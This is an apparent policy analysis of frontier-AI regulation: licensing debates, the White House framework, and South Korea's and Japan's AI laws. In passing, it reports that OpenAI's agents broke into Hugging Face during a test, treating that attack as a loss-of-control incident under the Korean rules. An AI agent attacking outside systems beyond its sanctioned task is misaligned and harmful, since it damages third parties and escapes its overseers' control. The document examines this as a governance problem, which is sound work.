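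But some harms arise before a model has any users. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, no patient, borrower or passenger was involved, so no sector regulator had a reason to watch. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that frontier rules should often address a developer's procedures and activities rather than the properties of its models. Its examples include how a company handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems, neither of which a regulator of hospitals or banks would see.

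Sector regulators also usually lack the authority to make a developer fix its model. If twenty regulators each tested the same model for the same weakness, they would waste a lot of effort, and most would lack the staff to do it properly.

The sectoral argument therefore counts heavily against a body with a very wide remit, such as Jayapal's charter authority or the AI Authority in Lord Holmes's bill, but much less against an office that deals only with the developers of frontier models. Overlap would still be a nuisance. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief, warns that an "AI super-regulator" could create redundant or conflicting jurisdiction. For example, a frontier office might require a safeguard against questions about pathogens that stops a diagnostic tool from answering a doctor. A statute would have to specify whether the frontier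 office or the FDA had final authority.

### The White House position

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), is mostly about state laws and takes no position on a new federal agency. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some broadband money.

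One clause directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees broadcasting and telephone networks, to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would displace conflicting state laws. The administration was therefore willing to at least consider binding federal rules for developers, provided an existing agency wrote them.

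In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026, the White House said that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommended relying instead on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. Unlike earlier White House documents on AI, the framework explicitly asks Congress to legislate, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes. It has no legal force unless Congress does so.

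The framework's wording leaves room for a testing institute that wrote no rules, since it would not be a "rulemaking body". Elsewhere, the framework asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could also argue that an Under Secretary inside the Commerce Department is not a new body, but that reading seems strained because the Under Secretary would be a new official with new power to write rules for AI developers.

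The framework's recommendation against a new federal rulemaking body matters more because the White House would also bar states from regulating AI development, which it considers an interstate matter with implications for foreign policy and national security. States could not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. If Congress adopted these recommendations, neither a new federal body nor a state could write rules for training, and sector agencies would still oversee only applications. Developers would remain subject to general laws and their own voluntary commitments. This position is coherent for someone who thinks the risks from training are small or that voluntary testing will control them, but the framework does not argue for either claim.

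Not all officials have held to this position. Before the June 2026 order ruled out mandatory licensing, some publicly likened the planned federal review of models to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. A Hoover Institution overview describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had withdrawn, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

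### What a model would have to pass

Licensing requires a standard for applicants to meet, and many critics doubt that anyone can write one. Guha and colleagues compare the problem with car crash tests, which work because engineers know how real crashes happen and can reproduce them. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know all its uses when training ends, so a tester cannot know which failures will matter.

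Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), examine what they call approval regulation, which combines required experiments with a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple version would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define and the harms are so uncertain that nobody can put sensible probabilities on them. A drug trial can deal with a known chance of side effects, but it is much less useful when nobody knows what to look for.

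Defining the product is harder still because it keeps changing. Thierer and Chilson note that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily. A licensing agency would have to decide which updates require a new application. Requiring one for every change might lead developers to put off repairing faults, but requiring one too rarely could let a company license a harmless model and then train it further into a dangerous one. The FDA is trying out plans that let it approve certain future changes in advance, but Guha and colleagues doubt that its methods and timelines would suit frontier models. The FDA's median review time for a standard drug application was 10.1 months in 2018. Lord Tarassenko estimates that two more generations of models would arrive while officials were reviewing the first.

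Advocates of testing can answer part of this objection, because a test for a catastrophic capability doesn't require a list of every use. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a well-defended network by giving it one to attack, and AISI already does work of this kind. But they still have to decide how often the model must succeed before its release becomes unacceptable, and how much credit to give the developer's safeguards. The critics are right that neither question has an agreed answer.

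The lack of a standard is also a problem outside licensing. Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and a jury in a negligence case would have to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. An office that only collected incident reports would largely avoid this problem.

Guha and colleagues also question whether regulators would be testing the right thing. They found that Wikipedia gave pointers on creating a pandemic similar to those researchers had obtained from chatbots. If so, governments might do more good by regulating laboratories and suppliers of biological materials. They add that similar fears about amateur synthetic biology in 2010 largely did not come true. The Wikipedia comparison is weak evidence about newer models, which are far more capable. Still, it seems right that a test should measure what a model adds to the help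 already available. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk takes this approach for weapons by counting only help that is not public.

### Whether a licence could be enforced

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object that the people most likely to misuse a model would not apply for a licence. The usual answer is to make data centres report customers who use a great deal of computing power. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), they argue that this would work for a few years at most, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling.

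Critics of a new agency argue that a government cannot easily watch everyone who can afford to train a capable model, and they give two examples. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. At the same rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. The second example is Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which trained on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the cloud prices the critics quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They put the cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less.

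Thierer argued in TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* that stopping unlicensed training would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and he doubted that China would follow the same rules. Guha and colleagues write that export controls on software have proved so hard to enforce that governments now concentrate on hardware, and that companies alter their products to escape the hardware controls too.

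These arguments are persuasive for models well behind the frontier, but less so for the frontier itself, where training still needs thousands of specialised chips. A dangerous capability will usually appear in the most expensive models first and reach cheaper ones later. A regulator that spotted it early could warn hospitals, software companies and laboratories before it spread. A few years' warning could therefore be valuable, but only if governments used the time to prepare.

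The objection is also weaker against regulators that do not try to control who may train a model. A duty to report incidents or give testers access can work well if it binds the few large companies at the frontier, even if small developers escape it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind several of the incidents of 2026, are easy to find and have a lot to lose.

### Who would gain from a licence

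Large companies can spread the cost of obtaining a licence over far more revenue than small ones can. A 2023 article in the libertarian magazine Reason about the Blumenthal–Hawley framework argues that licensing favours firms with money to spend on dealing with officials. Guha and colleagues cite the pharmaceutical industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion. Few start-ups could afford even a fraction of that, although the figure covers research and development generally and so overstates what a licence alone would cost.

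Kapoor and Narayanan argue that market concentration is itself a safety risk. When thousands of applications run on one model, a single weakness exposes all of them. If most employers screen applicants with the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be turned away by all of them. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may discuss with much of the public. A licensing law might therefore reduce the chance of one kind of disaster while making other harms more likely.

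The claim that licensing would shield incumbents conflicts with the claim that it is unenforceable, because a licence that anyone can ignore will not keep rivals out. Both could be partly true if start-ups obeyed the law and criminals or foreign laboratories did not. That would be the worst result, since the law would burden those who complied without providing much protection. Whether it would happen depends mainly on how easily regulators can still detect dangerous training.

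The usual answer to the competition argument is to exempt small developers. A compute threshold does this without regard to customers or revenue, and the FRONTIER Act adds tests of size. For a company that isn't exempt, delay might hurt more than the fee, particularly if a larger rival is already selling a model.

Regulating only companies or models above a threshold also creates problems. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* argues that a start-up would lose its incentive to grow past the threshold. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* finds licensing especially inadequate if it covers only the largest efforts. In 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licensing dominant platforms, which they defined by users and sales. Guha and colleagues observe that OpenAI was fairly obscure until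 it released ChatGPT, so such a test could miss the next company like it. The legal think tank LawAI (2025) recommends compute as a first filter, combined with tiers, exemptions and possibly capability tests. That seems better than any single measure, though each addition makes it harder for a company to know which rules apply to it.

An exemption for small firms would not help the developer of a large open-weight model. A licence that required continuing control over published copies would amount to a ban on open release. R Street Institute adds that many people may modify an open model, which makes it hard to say who must comply. Open release has safety benefits because outsiders can find faults that the developer missed, but it also lets anyone try to remove the safeguards. For a model near a dangerous capability, legislators would have to choose between keeping those benefits and avoiding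 that risk, and a licensing agency would probably choose caution. A reporting duty would harm open developers much less, since they can describe a model before publishing it.

### Leaving it to the courts

Opponents of a regulator often prefer liability law. R Street Institute wants regulation based on outcomes and actual evidence of harm rather than on how developers build their systems. A judge decides on facts instead of forecasts, can apply existing legal principles to new technology, and doesn't need Congress to define a frontier model. The threat of damages also gives developers, who know the most about their models, a reason to look for faults that no official has thought of.

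Liability covers some harms that sector regulators do not. Hugging Face could in principle sue over the July attack even though OpenAI was only testing its models, because a claim for damage does not require a sale. Liability seems well suited to cases like this one, which had a single identifiable victim and a defendant that could afford to pay.

The law is still unsettled, however. In October 2025 *Reason* pointed to two cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, that could clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. Both followed the suicides of teenagers who had formed close relationships with chatbots. When courts develop the law case by case, they make rules only after people have been hurt, and they may make none if the parties settle.

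Advocates of licensing point out that the damages after a catastrophe could far exceed what the developer owns. Victims might also struggle to prove which model helped an attacker, particularly if the attacker used an open copy on a private machine. The White House framework would weaken liability further in the cases that most worry these advocates, because someone who builds a weapon with a model's help is a third party acting unlawfully. Anyone who opposes a regulator because they think the courts can do the job should also oppose that recommendation.

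Liability and regulation can support each other. A regulator's test reports and incident records would help a victim show what the developer knew. The argument from liability therefore casts doubt on the need for any regulator that acts before harm occurs, whether or not it issues licences, but it does not show that having both would be worse than having liability alone.

Courts might also limit what a regulator could do. Thierer and Chilson suggest that if computer code is speech, so are algorithms, and the First Amendment would apply. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that the amendment may give models and their outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation. A licensing law would also have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the government must follow a fair procedure before taking that interest away. Free-speech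 claims could affect milder laws too. The December 2025 order tells the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and a company could challenge a federal reporting duty on the same grounds.

### What the critics would accept instead

Most of these critics want some change. In testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025, Thierer urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework (Thierer 2025). Guha and his co-authors favour adverse event reporting and third-party audits under government oversight. They argue in the Stanford HAI brief that these would let the government learn about risks and check companies' claims without greatly expanding its own capacity. They acknowledge that many of their concerns about licensing also apply to registration, disclosure and audits.

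In 2023, R Street gave guarded approval to a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, calling it a reasonable starting point because it needed no new agency or formal licence. The bill would have required developers of AI systems for critical infrastructure, criminal justice and similar uses to give the Commerce Department a risk assessment 30 days before release. Developers would have certified their own compliance with testing standards. For some breaches, the department could have fined a company or prohibited it from deploying a system. R Street warned that the department might turn into a "de facto licensing regulator".

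These alternatives still need officials to read the reports, oversee the auditors and revise the standards. Putting those officials in an existing department would satisfy an objection to new agencies as such. But if they have the power to block a release when a company breaks the rules, many of the arguments about standards, updates and open models still apply.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have a wide range of academics, companies and non-profit groups build and evaluate the most capable models. These groups could find faults that a single regulator would miss. But outsiders can properly evaluate a closed model only if its developer gives them access, and their essay *AI as Normal Technology* proposes no way to compel a developer that refuses.

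## South Korea and Japan: a short statute with details set by the executive

South Korea and Japan have each passed a national AI law without creating a new regulator. Both legislatures wrote a fairly short statute of aims and general duties and left the details to the existing government. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places binding duties on companies, while presidential decrees and ministry notices determine which companies must comply and how. Japan relies more on plans and guidance than on decrees. Its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy, directs the government to issue guidelines and advice, and contains no penalties.

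South Korea and Japan offer a partial test of relying on existing departments, which many opponents of a new American agency prefer. The test is partial because most frontier developers are American, and a ministry in Seoul or Tokyo has less power over them than one in Washington would.

### Why the drafters left so much open

Both governments presented their laws largely as ways to build an AI industry. Article 1 of the Korean Act, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), aims to protect human rights and dignity while strengthening national competitiveness through "essential regulations". The science ministry described its plan for the decree as "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Japan aims to become the "friendliest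 country to develop and utilize AI" while mitigating risks, according to the government's summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. But in early 2024 the Japanese government had signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

A legislature can also agree on a general text sooner than on a detailed one. Park (2026) recounts in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that Korean officials put an AI law on the agenda in December 2019. Eleven bills failed in the 2020–2024 National Assembly, and members introduced nineteen more in the next one. When a merged bill reached the legislation committee in December 2024, the committee's chairman urged colleagues to pass it first and fix any unfinished parts by amendment. The Assembly passed it nine days later.

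Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who sits on the government's AI strategy committee, gives a less flattering explanation. He writes that the ministry valued speed over a complete and consistent text, and combined promotion with regulation so that industry, civic groups and progressive legislators would each get something. Park is not neutral, since he had advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the European Union's approach, but his account fits the result. People who disagree about how strict the rules should be can all vote for a duty to "ensure safety", which leaves the ministry to settle the disagreement.

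### What the Korean Act fixes and what it leaves open

Most of the Act promotes the AI industry. Its articles include support for start-ups, data centres, AI clusters and companies expanding abroad (Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI, 2026). The main duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36, and nearly all of them depend on details the executive has to set.

| Subject | What the Act states | What the executive supplies |
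|---|---|---|
| The largest models (Article 32) | Manage risks throughout the system's life, respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the minister | The compute threshold by decree, and the methods and filing rules by notice |
| Transparency (Article 31) | Tell users that a product relies on AI, and label AI-generated output | The form of notices and labels, and the exceptions, by decree |
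| High-impact AI (Articles 33 and 34) | Ten areas of use, and five kinds of safeguard | Further areas by decree, details by notice, and examples by guideline |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | "Endeavor" to assess effects on fundamental rights | Content and method by decree |
| Foreign companies (Article 36) | Appoint a representative in Korea | The size at which the duty begins, by decree |

"High-impact AI" means a system that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and that operates in a sensitive area such as energy, medical devices, hiring, lending or schools. The five safeguards are a risk management plan, an explanation plan, a plan to protect users, human oversight, and records. The Act also lets the strategy committee add further safeguards by resolution.

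The decree requires a foreign company to appoint a representative if it has total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million users in Korea, or if it has previously been fined under the Act.

The Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree. If the decree set it at 10^30 operations, Article 32 would apply to nothing, and if it set it at 10^23, the article would burden many companies that the Assembly probably never had in mind. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would instead set the figure and allow officials only to raise it.

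### From Article 32 to 10^26 operations

Article 24 of the decree applies the safety duty to a system only if its training used at least 10^26 operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and its risks could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists the same tests but describes the threshold as operations "per second", whereas the Act refers to a cumulative total, as the American bills do.

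An earlier draft of the decree contained the compute threshold but left the other criteria to a ministry notice, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Moving those criteria into the decree gave developers a little more certainty, though applying them still requires judgement. For example, if a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations was the best in the world when it was released but is ordinary two years later, its developer could argue that it no longer uses state-of-the-art technology and that the rules no longer cover it, even if it is still just as dangerous.

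A system must meet all three tests, so the two that call for judgement can exempt a model above the compute threshold but can't bring in a dangerous one below it. A biology model trained with 10^25 operations would fall outside Article 32 however much it helped someone to make a pathogen, although it might count as high-impact AI if someone used it in one of the listed areas. Park thinks the figure needs reconsidering because models increasingly gain ability from the computation they do while answering a question, which a count of training operations misses. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) objects to the threshold as a blunt obligation and prefers oversight based on how systems perform.

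The notice and the guideline rank below the decree. Article 32 requires the minister to publish the methods for managing risk and the rules for submitting results. The ministry therefore included a safety notice in its first package of draft rules, in September 2025, as Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes. The ministry assigned Korea's AI Safety Institute to write the accompanying guideline.

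Eichen describes what these texts require of a developer. It must look for risks using research, past incidents and attacks by its own testers, and update its assessments every quarter. Its risk assessors must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. The higher the risk, the harder it is to proceed without senior approval. After each fix, the developer must repeat the assessment to confirm that the fix worked. A separate team handles incidents, which include harmful outputs, leaks of personal information and loss of control.

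A developer must tell the ministry about an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven days and report on the resolution within 15. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours for the first report. A developer must also file documents on its safety measures within three months of determining whether a model meets the three tests, and again within a month if a change to the model increases the risk. The developer seems to make that determination itself, in which case a slow determination can also delay the filing.

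Eichen describes the guidelines as interpretive and not legally binding. A developer that misses a deadline in the decree or notice has probably broken the law, but departing from the guidelines only goes against the ministry's interpretation of it. Most companies will follow the guidelines anyway, because the officials who wrote them also decide whom to investigate. But a company with good lawyers and a serious disagreement could argue that the ministry's interpretation is wrong.

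Under Article 32, a developer sends its results to the ministry and can release the model without waiting for a reply or approval. No licensed private verifier checks the work either, although Article 30 provides government support for verification and certification. The Korean system therefore resembles the reporting duties in the FRONTIER Act but lacks the independent assessment that the bill adds for the largest companies.

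### Who runs the Korean system

The Ministry of Science and ICT drafts the decree, issues notices and guidelines, investigates companies and gives orders. It also runs much of the government's support for the AI industry. Park traces its AI division to a former communications ministry that began as a postal agency and gradually extended its authority to telephone networks, internet services and online platforms. He thinks this history explains why the ministry wanted a single AI law for all industries and why it tends to think about protecting a service's customers.

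The national AI committee, now called the National AI Strategy Committee or the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy (국가인공지능전략위원회), sets the direction of policy. In its three-year plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the committee aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and treats reform of AI regulation as one of twelve strategic fields. It held about a hundred meetings in the three months before it produced a draft. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* counts 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations in the final version of February 2026.

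Article 12 of Korea's statute provides for its AI Safety Institute, and campaigners in Britain want similar statutory status for AISI. The Korean institute supplies expertise and drafts guidance, while the ministry investigates and gives orders. A future minister would find it harder to abolish the Korean institute than to rename AISI, but if a developer refused to give the institute access to a model, the ministry would have to handle the refusal.

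### Orders, fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Article 43 allows fines for three breaches: failing to tell users in advance that a product relies on AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. Neglecting the safety duty for the largest models is not one of them, so the ministry would first have to find the breach and order the developer to fix it, and could fine the developer only if it refused.

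A $20,000 penalty is trivial for a frontier developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, most breaches would carry a maximum penalty of $1 million a day, a rate that reaches $20,000 in about 29 minutes. The order probably matters more than the penalty. A public finding that a model is unsafe could lead its developer to lose customers in Korea and attract the attention of regulators elsewhere, though a company willing to accept the publicity would lose very little by ignoring the order.

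Even these fines are on hold. In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year, with help for companies in the meantime. According to Park, the ministry also limited investigations during that year to serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. Eichen notes that it can still issue corrective orders. Unless the ministry changes its policy, the earliest date for a fine is 22 January 2027.

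IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the framework "largely an empty shell" and expects real oversight to come from privacy law. That criticism seems about right on punishment but too harsh on the incident reports and safety filings, which would give officials information they could not otherwise demand.

### How guidelines changed who the law protects

The rules on high-impact AI show most clearly how much the Assembly delegated. The Act places duties on "AI business operators" for the benefit of "users", meaning people or organisations that receive AI products or services. Many readers assumed that a company using AI to make decisions about other people would be an operator. But the ministry worried about burdening every industry, so its guidelines treat such a company as a user.

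Park illustrates the effect with hiring software. One company develops it, a second resells it, and a third uses it to choose between job applicants. Under EU law, the developer and the hiring company both have duties to protect the applicant. Under the Korean guidelines, the developer and the reseller have the duties, and they owe most of them to the hiring company. The Act provides for an impact assessment for the applicant, but operators need only try to carry one out, and the ministry can neither order them to do so nor fine them if they don't. The guidelines do encourage operators to consider people in the applicant's position, which Park finds confusing because the statute gives little basis for it.

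The decree and guidelines narrowed the law in other ways. They exempt medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and autonomous ships from some or all of the duties if these comply with their own sectors' rules. An AI system usually doesn't count as high-impact if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision.

Each of these choices is defensible, since a small business that buys hiring software can't examine how it works, and a nuclear plant already has a regulator. But choosing between the hiring company and the applicant decides whom the law is for, and officials don't know more about that than legislators do. The Act left room for this choice by never clearly distinguishing the companies that develop, sell and use AI, and the ministry preferred to reinterpret it rather than ask the Assembly to amend it.

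Companies can't fully rely on the result either, because guidelines do not bind the courts. Park thinks the most natural reading of "AI use business operator" would cover the hiring company after all. If a court agreed with him, thousands of employers and hospitals that had followed official advice might have unmet legal duties.

### Japan's headquarters, plan and guidelines

Japan's Act leaves much less detail for the government to set because it imposes so little. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) has 28 articles. It defines AI-related technology in one broad sentence and has no category for frontier models and no compute threshold. Parliament approved it on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*.

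The main institution is an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters under the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters is thus the cabinet meeting on AI, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat. This gives it plenty of authority inside the government, and it can ask other agencies and local governments for documents and explanations.

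The headquarters drafts an AI Basic Plan, which the prime minister submits to the cabinet for a decision and then publishes. The plan covers basic policy and what the government should do to promote AI research and use. The cabinet adopted the first one in December 2025. Under the Act, changes need the same cabinet decision, so the government can revise the plan without going back to parliament. Such a plan directs ministries and budgets but does not impose legal duties on companies.

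Article 13 directs the government to issue guidelines "in accordance with the purport of the international norms" so that people develop and use AI appropriately. Article 3 identifies the main concerns, including crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and calls for transparency in development and use. A company that disregards a guideline does not commit an offence under the Act.

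Article 16 comes closest to creating a regulator's power. The government must collect information on AI in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which misuse or poor methods have infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. It then gives companies and research institutes guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". These might include publicly naming a company that ignored advice, but the Act doesn't expressly provide for this.

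Article 7 of the Japanese Act requires businesses that develop, provide or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures, and Article 25 allows the headquarters to ask anyone for help when it finds this particularly necessary. The Act contains no fine, no power to enter premises and no order that a court could enforce, so officials could not force a developer to show them an unreleased model. On paper, the duty to cooperate still goes further than anything AISI can invoke in Britain. The Act doesn't mention foreign companies, although debates in parliament indicated that it should apply to them too, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

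Under the Act, cabinet orders, the nearest Japanese equivalent of the Korean decree, settle only how the headquarters works and when some provisions take effect. A cabinet order could not turn the duty to cooperate into an obligation to test a model, because the Act doesn't delegate that choice. Japan would need another statute for that. Article 10 does call for any necessary legislation, and a final clause requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends and social and economic change.

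There is a reasonable case for starting this way. As with S. 2938, studying the problem first should lead to better rules later, and companies that depend on official goodwill may follow advice without a threat. Domestic firms that deal with the ministries every week are the most likely to do so, while a developer in San Francisco that regards Japan as one market among many is much less likely to.

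### The record up to December 2026

Korean companies had little time to read the final rules because the ministry spent nearly all of the year the Assembly had allowed between enactment and enforcement writing them. The ministry had planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but didn't release the first version until September. The final decree came out on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, and most of the guidelines came out the day it did.

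The government's statements suggest that the stricter parts of the Act applied to almost nobody at first. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad met the threshold of 10^26 operations, although officials expected some to do so soon. Park agrees that no Korean model met it, but he cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, of 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both models were already public when the government gave its assessment. The estimates could be wrong, since developers rarely publish their compute, or officials may have considered only confirmed figures. Newer models from the leading American companies have probably passed the threshold by now.

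Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the government knew of no domestic service that qualified as high-impact AI in January, though highly automated cars might later. The rules on notices and labels therefore had the most immediate effect on Korean companies. The safety duty for the largest models fell on foreign developers, if it fell on anyone. This duty puts little burden on Korean industry but is awkward to enforce, because an order against an American developer could turn into a trade dispute. Park writes that Seoul has weighed the views of American companies carefully for this reason.

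The Assembly has already amended the Act, though mainly to help the industry. An amendment passed at the end of December 2025 and became law on 20 January 2026, two days before the original Act took effect. It renamed the national committee, widened its membership and mandate, and created a legal basis for AI research institutes, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. In May the ministry proposed changes to the decree to implement the rest of the amendment, which was due to take effect on 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes two changes, neither of which concerns frontier models. One would create a scheme to identify AI products that public bodies should consider first when buying. The other would add job seekers, farmers and others to the groups that policymakers must consider because they have difficulty using AI.

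Attempts to change the regulatory half have come from opposite directions. In April 2025 Jeonga Hwang, one of the few former scientists on the Assembly's science committee, proposed a bill to delay enforcement for three years, but it failed to win support there. The National Human Rights Commission objected to postponing the rules, and civic groups complained that the Act neglected people whom AI harms. The strategy committee considered a delay and rejected it as impractical. Its action plan instead calls for amending the Act later, on the ground that the regulatory provisions "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". Governments do not usually describe their own new laws this way. Park helped to develop the proposals behind the plan. Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported growing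 support for discussing amendments as soon as enforcement began.

It is unclear whether either government used its law in response to the AI incidents of summer 2026. The Korean rules count loss of control as a safety incident, so OpenAI might have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 24 hours if its models met the three tests. OpenAI could have replied that it was still testing the models and had not provided them to anyone in Korea. The duty to manage risks covers the whole life of a system, which suggests that testing counts, but the Act applies to foreign conduct only when it affects the Korean market or users there. The ministry would therefore have had to show that the break-in harmed Korean developers who keep their work on the platform. If it succeeded, it could have ordered OpenAI to correct its safeguards.

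Japan's government would have faced fewer legal questions because it had fewer powers. Article 16 covers trends abroad as well as at home, so officials could have studied the attack, asked OpenAI for an explanation and advised Japanese developers on how to isolate their tests. These steps would have been useful and would not have depended on a compute threshold, but OpenAI would have been free to ignore the request.

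### Compared with the American and British designs

| Design | Who writes the details | How independent the writer is | Sanction | Does one body promote and regulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The president by decree, and the science ministry by notice and guideline | Part of the government | Orders, then a fine of up to 30 million won | Yes, the ministry |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | The cabinet by plan, and the government by guideline | The prime minister chairs the headquarters | None | Yes, though the regulatory part is only guidance |
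| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | An Under Secretary of Commerce, on a limited list of subjects | The Secretary of Commerce makes the appointment | Up to $1 million a day for most breaches and $10 million for defying an emergency order | Partly, since the department also promotes American business |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Not specified | The oversight body is independent | Refusal of a licence, and legal liability | No |
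| Commons committee proposal, 2026 | Ministers decide which risks are acceptable, with evidence from AISI | A separate regulator enforces the result | Power to pause, prohibit or suspend | No |

How much a legislature delegates does not determine how strict the resulting law is. Korea's Assembly gave the executive more freedom over frontier models than the FRONTIER Act would, and the executive used it to keep the rules narrow. A different government could use the same articles to lower the threshold and widen the list of high-impact uses, but it could not raise the maximum fine, which the Korean statute fixes. Someone who wants a demanding regulator should therefore be cautious about copying that statute and hoping officials will make it stricter later.

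Neither the South Korean nor the Japanese law gives anyone outside the current government the power to write rules. This helps voters know whom to blame, but it also means that a South Korean president who wants the country to be one of the top three AI powers appoints the minister who decides how much safety work to require. The strategy committee provided some check by openly criticising the ministry, but its main complaint was that the rules placed unclear and inconsistent burdens on developers. Civic groups and the Human Rights Commission wanted stronger protection for the public but could only make recommendations.

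The sanctions differ so much that they probably serve different purposes. South Korea's fine of $20,000 can persuade a start-up to label its output, and Japan does not try to compel companies at all. The American and British proposals are meant to restrain a developer that wants to release a model when it should not.

Combining promotion and regulation in one ministry has a practical benefit, because officials who fund data centres and meet developers regularly will understand the industry better than a new agency would. It may also affect which problems they address first. In KLRI's list of articles, the new ones inserted between the old, such as 17-2 and 22-3, are all in the chapter on promoting AI. They cover help with the cost of using AI products and support for research institutes, while the fixes to the safety rules that the strategy committee requested were still pending when the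 Act took effect.

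## Who can change the technical rules, and how fast

Supporters of broad rulemaking authority argue that an agency can change a rule faster than Congress can change a law. But even an agency may be too slow for frontier AI, and speed helps little if the statute gives the agency power over the wrong detail or lets it move a threshold in only one direction.

### Principles and rules

A rule such as a speed limit tells drivers exactly what to do, and the police can enforce it with a camera, but it may allow 60 miles an hour in thick fog. A principle such as "drive at a reasonable speed" covers fog without amendment, but drivers have to guess what a court will think reasonable.

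*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between rules and principles to frontier AI. Rules give companies more certainty and usually cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking or a search for loopholes. Principles last longer and let companies develop better safeguards, but violations are harder to prove.

They advise starting mostly with principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and adding rules as good practice emerges. In the meantime, regulators would watch developers closely, perhaps from permanent desks in the companies' offices. Regulators might also require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A few rules could come immediately, including a list of the information that developers must report. A rule that matched safeguards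 to dangerous capabilities would be premature, because experts disagree widely about which safeguards are adequate.

Schuett and colleagues base this advice on several assumptions and accept that more detailed rules might be better if some of them are wrong. They assume that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can design them. This is plausible, since a reviewer can often spot a flaw in an argument without being able to write a better one. They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, but admit that this could favour either principles or detailed rules. A company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road.

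American nuclear regulation began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s. The detailed requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and many people also found them too burdensome. But the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology, whereas an AI regulator would start with less expertise than the companies it oversaw.

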